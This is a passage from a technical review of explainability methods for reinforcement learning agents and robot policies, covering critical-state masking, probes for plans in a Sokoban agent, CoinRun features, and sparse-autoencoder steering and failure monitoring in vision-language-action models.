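The network attack produced the most practical result. In one failed episode, the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. AIRS marked a step in the middle as the most important, and when the researchers replaced the action there with a random one, the agent went on to take over the whole network. AIRS identified only the step, so the researchers had to work out the cause themselves. They found two faults in the reward of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for such attacks. It rewarded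 attacks between machines the agent already controlled, and it didn't penalise wasted time. Correcting both raised the success rate from 89.3% to 99.7% on one type of network and from 80.5% to 92.5% on another. Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

### Finding the moments that don't matter

EDGE and AIRS both depend on how well a model can predict the reward. In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that this prediction adds errors, and that EDGE's model is too limited for long episodes. Their method experiments on the agent directly, using a second network, the mask, to make it act randomly at some steps. They train the mask with reinforcement learning to minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|, where η(π̄) is the agent's usual expected reward and η(π) is its expected reward with the mask. They also require a minimum share of random steps, because otherwise the mask could minimise the difference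 by never interfering. The less likely the mask is to interfere at a step, the more important the method rates that step.

The mask measures steps in combination, so the result can be ambiguous, as it can with interchangeable features. If a Pong agent can move into position at either of two moments, the mask can randomise either one but not both, so it may mark either as important.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified how the mask is trained. If random actions are never better than the policy's own on average, a mask that swaps them in can't raise the expected reward. Minimising the difference in expected reward between the masked and original agents is then the same as maximising the masked agent's reward. A small bonus for each random step stops the mask from doing nothing. The simpler method reduced training time by 16.8% on average, with similar fidelity.

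They then used the important moments to improve agents. Some training episodes start from an important state and the rest from the usual beginning, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To find out how much the explanation contributes, they repeated the procedure with states picked at random from the agent's episodes. The table shows the average reward.

| Task | Before | Random states | Important states |
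|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

In the three robot tasks, random states produced 86% to 94% of the improvement, so the explanation added little. In driving, they produced only about a fifth. A likely reason is that a walking robot repeats the same movements, so most moments are similar, while a drive has a few dangerous moments.

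This comparison also casts doubt on an earlier repair. Yu and colleagues retrained a driving agent on the steps that AIRS marked as important, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%, but they didn't report results from retraining it on other steps. When Cheng and colleagues trained a driving agent only from important states, its reward fell from 10.3 to 7.6, which they attribute to overfitting. Both results may be right, since the studies used different agents and explanation methods, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation was responsible for the improvement.

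StateMask and RICE need a simulator, and RICE must be able to restart it from any state. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) instead predicts returns from video alone, without recorded actions. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the masking approach to several agents that share information about which states to mask.

### The same actions for different reasons

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can imitate a policy without explaining it. Suppose a Pong policy follows the opponent's paddle. Because the opponent follows the ball, a decision tree fitted to the policy may test the ball's position instead. The tree would predict nearly every move but be wrong about what the policy responds to. DAgger won't correct this, because the opponent also follows the ball in the new games it collects.

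One reply is that many users want to predict or repair a policy, and that both goals require only behaviour. The faults in Microsoft's simulator support this, since nobody had to look inside the attacking agent to find them. In another example, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from their copies, mirrored them and let them override the network. If a rule pushes a cart right when its pole leans right, the mirrored rule pushes it left when the pole leans left. This could improve the network where it handled one side worse than the other. In the inverted double pendulum, 38% of the mirrored rules they tried raised the return, by up to 5%. In Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, none did.

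The reply holds for repairs, because anyone can check whether a repaired agent does better. It holds for predictions only while conditions stay close to those in the recordings. When the opponent becomes invisible, the tree that tests the ball predicts that the agent will play as before, but the agent's performance collapses. Similarly, proving that a small tree never takes a dangerous action doesn't prove the same of the network, which may still take that action in a state where the two differ.

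Replacing the network with its tree copy removes the problem, because the tree's tests are then the real reasons for the actions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest doing this with their rules. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) learn a short, readable program for scheduling factory jobs without using a network. Like other methods with built-in explanations, neither can explain a network that is already in use.

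Researchers can answer part of the objection by choosing the states themselves. For example, if the Pong policy moves its paddle down when the ball is high and the opponent's paddle is low, it is probably following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. Elashkin and Grumberg's search runs tests of this kind systematically, though the frames may be unlike those the policy was trained on.

Even a complete record of the action a policy takes for every input would not show how it chooses those actions. Two networks could always choose the same action through different internal steps. One might compute where the ball will land, while the other relies on a large store of memorised positions. Further training could then change them in different ways, but no test of their current inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

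## Can features inside the network explain what input maps cannot?

A saliency map shows which parts of the input a policy depends on, but not what the network computes from them. To find that out, researchers have to look at the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They can read these numbers while the policy runs, or change them and watch what the agent does.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

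*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. One careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no world model, yet it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before moving. This suggests that it uses the time to plan, but it could also be relying on complicated rules of thumb.

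The agent's network has three recurrent layers. Each layer holds 32 activations for every square of the board and updates them three times per move. The researchers guessed that a planning agent might represent two things for each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct values by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

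To find out whether the activations contain this information, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. For each value k, it has a list of weights w_k and computes a logit from the 32 activations g at a square:

l_k = w_k · g

A probe with only 5 × 32 = 160 weights can't compute a Sokoban solution on its own. If it predicts the agent's later moves from the agent's activations, the agent must already have done most of the computation. Probes given the raw board instead of the activations did far worse.

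The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples a route grew forward from a box, and in others backward from a target. Sometimes the agent seemed to abandon a blocked route and form a longer one. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra updates, as one would expect if it were refining a plan.

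A probe can also find information that the policy never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations in levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route (g′ = g + w_never), and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at its start. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route to solve the level, out of 200 levels of each type.

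| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights had a similar overall size. Their results for the agent's own route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some random changes also diverted the agent. The probe weights diverted it almost every time, for all five separately trained probes. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan. Bush and colleagues did not use saliency maps because they considered them too open to subjective interpretation, citing Atrey and colleagues.

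The method depends on guessing the right concepts. If a probe fails, the agent may have no plan, or it may represent one in a form nobody thought of. Sokoban makes guessing easier because the board is a grid and the network keeps separate activations for each square. The researchers also found signs of planning in a convolutional network without memory and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

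### Do readable features need varied training?

An algorithm can instead propose the features, and people then work out what each one responds to. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* for an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin to reach and enemies and buzzsaws to dodge. They trained a convolutional network with PPO on randomly generated levels. For one layer, they calculated how much each activation contributed to the value estimate, then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few directions that accounted for most of these contributions. To label a direction, they looked at the image patches that activated it most. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

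The labels helped explain errors. In one frame, the value estimate, which here is roughly the probability of reaching the coin, jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. A saliency map might have marked the shape but would not have shown that the network was treating it as a coin.

Hilton and colleagues tested the labels by editing the network. To remove a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

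P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which makes that layer ignore anything along v. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share was 32.20%. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting them.

The researchers found readable features almost only in the layer that picks out objects, and the layout of objects is also what CoinRun randomises. The layers below and above it were hard to interpret, and the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. This led to their diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features for some aspect of a game if, and only if, that aspect varies enough in training. Varied layouts would therefore produce readable features for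 objects but not for colours or game rules. An agent that trains on few levels can memorise them and doesn't need a general coin detector.

To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels. Two researchers, who did not see the number of levels, then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The table shows averages over two agents and both judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
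|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were not very reliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess from the graphs how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

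If it is right, no tool of this kind can explain every policy. Every game of Pong has the same paddles, ball and background, so a policy that plays it well might contain few features that anyone could name. The same would apply to the policy of a robot that has only worked at one station. Policies trained on broad data would be easier to explain, even though their networks are far larger.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly on a larger policy, for example by training the same robot network on narrow and on varied data and comparing the features. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reuses the small CoinRun architecture in Heist, another game with generated levels. But it has no narrowly trained agent for comparison, because the small network learned the game only when it trained on an unlimited supply of levels.

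### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single activations are often hard to interpret because a network may represent more quantities than a layer has activations. Each activation then takes part in representing several quantities, an arrangement called superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe the standard design, which works as follows:

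1. Run the policy many times and record the vector of activations h at one layer.
2. An encoder turns h into a code z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc). The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code has one number per feature and is usually several times longer than h.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations from the code: ĥ = b_dec + Σ z_i d_i. Here d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i, and z_i is how strongly the feature is active.
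4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises active features.

Suppose h = (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild h exactly. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses only one feature. Some newer versions drop the penalty and fix the number of active features instead. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), for instance, keeps the 64 most active of 2,048 features and sets the rest to zero.

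The result is a dictionary of directions without names. Someone still has to find out what each feature responds to and whether the policy uses it. To test its use, researchers steer the feature, which means changing its activity while the policy runs. One way is to multiply z_i by a factor α and add only the resulting change to the original activations:

h′ = h + (α − 1) z_i d_i

In the example, α = 0 removes the third feature and leaves (0, 0), while α = 1.5 gives (4.5, 6). Scaling the feature this way keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. But it can't switch on an inactive feature, since 1.5 × 0 is still 0. Some researchers therefore clamp the feature at a fixed high value instead.

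This procedure requires neither images nor a list of actions. DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied it to DQNs on a toy problem and found some readable features. The dictionaries also contained many "dead" features, which never activated.

### Steering robots through their features

The first attempt to steer VLAs through named features, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), used neurons in the transformer's feedforward layers instead of an autoencoder. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to its layer's output, in proportion to the neuron's activity. Researchers can translate this vector into the words to which the language model would give the highest probability. If several of a neuron's top words relate to slowness, the neuron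 gets the label "slow". Häon and colleagues found that many neurons kept such meanings after robot training, although the model now outputs only actions.

They then held groups of 10 or 20 neurons at a constant activity. In ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator, OpenVLA moved its arm 27.73% further on average with "fast" groups than with "slow" ones. They also steered another VLA, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 robot arm. The "low" group produced the lowest movements and the "slow" group the slowest, while "high" and "fast" gave much the same results as no intervention. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions, and the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done at each step, so the test shows an effect on the predicted actions, not on a complete movement. The researchers also warn that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

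In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on OpenVLA and on both parts of π0.5 (the vision-language backbone and the action expert). Before interpreting any features, they checked how well the policies worked when the rebuilt activations ĥ replaced the real ones. The table gives success rates for some of the layers, averaged over LIBERO's four task groups.

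| Layer | Variance explained | Success, real activations | Success, rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The most accurate reconstruction in the table was useless for control. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 numbered bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin, and such errors accumulate until the arm stalls. Other autoencoders could fail in the same way, because the policy may need the tenth of a percent that they leave out.

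To choose which of thousands of features to test, the researchers started with the path of the robot's gripper. They found the smallest set of points that reproduces the path when joined by straight lines. These points usually mark moments such as a grasp or a release. The researchers grouped similar moments within each task and gave high scores to features whose activity spiked, rose or fell at those moments. They then set the top features to zero, one at a time, and averaged the success rates. For comparison, they did the same with the features that were most active over the whole task and with random features.

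| Layer | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, removing the event features did the most harm. The size of the change probably doesn't explain this, because removing the most active features alters the activations more but did less harm. In π0.5, the same procedure had almost no effect in the backbone, but in the action expert it nearly always made the robot fail. Removing the event features there did no more harm than removing the most active ones, so we can learn little about events from these scores.

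Even in OpenVLA, a feature that responds to an event in one task is not necessarily specific to that task. When Jin and colleagues removed features chosen for one task, success in other tasks fell almost as much as in the chosen task. The features probably belong to computations that many movements share.

Changing a feature can also alter how a robot moves without changing its success rate. Multiplying one action-expert feature's activity by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still completed all 30 trials. In another task, a different feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in 20 successful trials. The first feature came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the ranking. On a real robot, suppressing features made the arm stop farther from the poker chips named in the instruction, but the researchers could not reliably make it choose the other colour.

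### Giving features names that hold

Ahmed and colleagues wanted feature names that would hold on new episodes. Swann and colleagues had earlier named features by inspecting the episodes in which they were active, and had concluded that most features in VLAs were memorised, responding only to particular scenes or episodes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 was. These low shares seem to count against the diversity hypothesis, since VLAs train on varied data. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the shares were low because Swann and colleagues named features by hand and averaged the activations of all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder.

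They encoded each token separately and chose names by a fixed rule from a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". The rule uses two measures:

- Precision is the share of a feature's activations during which the concept is true.
- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active.

If a feature is active 100 times and the gripper closes next in 95 of those cases, the feature's precision is 0.95. If the gripper closes 500 times in all, the feature's recall is 0.19. Among the names that reached minimum levels of precision and recall, a feature got the one with the highest recall. The name counted only if it met the same requirements on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task not used to train the autoencoder or choose the names, and some features kept their names on that task.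 Under the same rule, no single neuron or random direction kept a name.

Even when a feature is named correctly, activating it may not have the effect its name suggests. In OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues took features named after movements and clamped them at high values. For 12 of the 14 movements, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. The feature for movement along +x accurately signalled that the arm was about to move that way, but clamping it cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. When random features were clamped, the share was 48%.

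The researchers also used the named features to detect failures. Their monitor measures how long each feature stays active and how often it switches on and off, then combines these numbers into a score using learned weights. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each feature. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. Someone watching the robot would see only that it missed the bowl.

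On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor caught 99% of the failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. In other tests the two were about equal. On a real robot, neither monitor's main version was clearly better than chance, perhaps because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

Explaining the failures was harder. A language model wrote short diagnoses based on the monitor's record and named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, which suggests that the list of concepts was too short to tell the failures apart.

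In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller agent whose task has a known answer. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent moves shapes into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. The study used only two rules, which required different buckets for every shape. The agent usually tried a move that fit one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected it. One autoencoder feature was active when the agent opened an episode by moving a circle to bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was guessing between the two rules.

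In every decision that involved a given bucket, at least one feature with a precision of at least 0.8 was active. But when any of these features for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. Features that are each precise can be imprecise as a group if they make different mistakes. The result is also limited evidence about hidden concepts, because the shape and bucket are the agent's own action, and the researchers trained the autoencoder to predict the action as well as to rebuild the activations. They did not steer any features, so the study does not show that the agent uses them.

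### Features with more than one dimension

An ordinary feature has one direction and can only be more or less active. Many quantities in robotics don't fit this form. A gripper's position, for instance, varies along three axes. An autoencoder may divide it among many features that each cover a small region, and someone then has to discover that those features belong together.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each direction with a block of several directions, usually three. The code for a block is a short vector z_g instead of a single number. Its length shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which version it is. The encoder keeps the blocks with the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. With blocks of size one, the method becomes an ordinary sparse autoencoder,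 so the two can be compared fairly.

The researchers used both methods to redirect a robot that had been instructed to put a named object in a basket. They changed features of the object's noun so that the robot would take a different object. With blocks, the robot put the new object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary autoencoder. Each intervention changed an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 ordinary features, but a block contains three numbers, so the counts understate the size of the interventions with blocks.

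The ordinary autoencoder did better than blocks in one test, which changed where the model perceived the objects and measured only its predicted actions. The autoencoder achieved 97.3% of the effect of swapping in the activations from a run with the other instruction, while blocks achieved 84.6%, though with about half as many features.

In another experiment, the researchers traced a feature back to the training data. The feature was a block in π0.5 that became active when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp. They found the moments in a large set of demonstrations when it was active, about 1.4% of the training tokens, and trained a new policy that did not learn to imitate the actions at those moments. They then closed the robot's gripper by hand before it reached an object and timed how long it took to reopen. The time rose from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials per method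 according to the paper's text, or from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15 according to its table. In either case, the new policy recovered far more slowly but still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Leaving out the same amount of randomly chosen data had little effect.

This is good evidence that the feature marks recovery, because the examples selected with it teach recovery. It doesn't show that the feature makes the original policy reopen its gripper. Testing that would require suppressing the feature in the original network during a failed grasp.

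### Using the method on another policy

Any neural network has activations, so probes and autoencoders can handle recurrent memories, joint readings and continuous actions, all of which blur-based maps handle poorly. But they require access to those activations. If a company offered a robot policy only as an online service, customers could blur the camera image but could not train an autoencoder on the policy's activations.

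The dictionaries don't transfer. Jin and colleagues trained a separate one for each group of tasks and each layer they studied in each part of each model. The block method used about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes. Training can also give different results on the same data. Two dictionaries that Ahmed and colleagues trained for OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

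Naming features also requires outside information. In simulation, software can record whether the bowl is in the gripper, and on their real robot Ahmed and colleagues obtained such labels from joint sensors and object outlines in the camera images. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the events, but they did not use its descriptions to choose features, and they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. For a policy that controls a power grid or a chemical plant, an engineer would first have to write the list of concepts, and the rule could assign only names from that list.

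Even reliable feature labels don't explain how the network computes one feature from another. Bush and colleagues inferred from pictures of plans as they formed that their Sokoban agent searches from both ends at once, but they did not identify the connections that carry out the search. Without knowing those connections, researchers can read and change the agent's plan but can't predict in which positions the search will fail.
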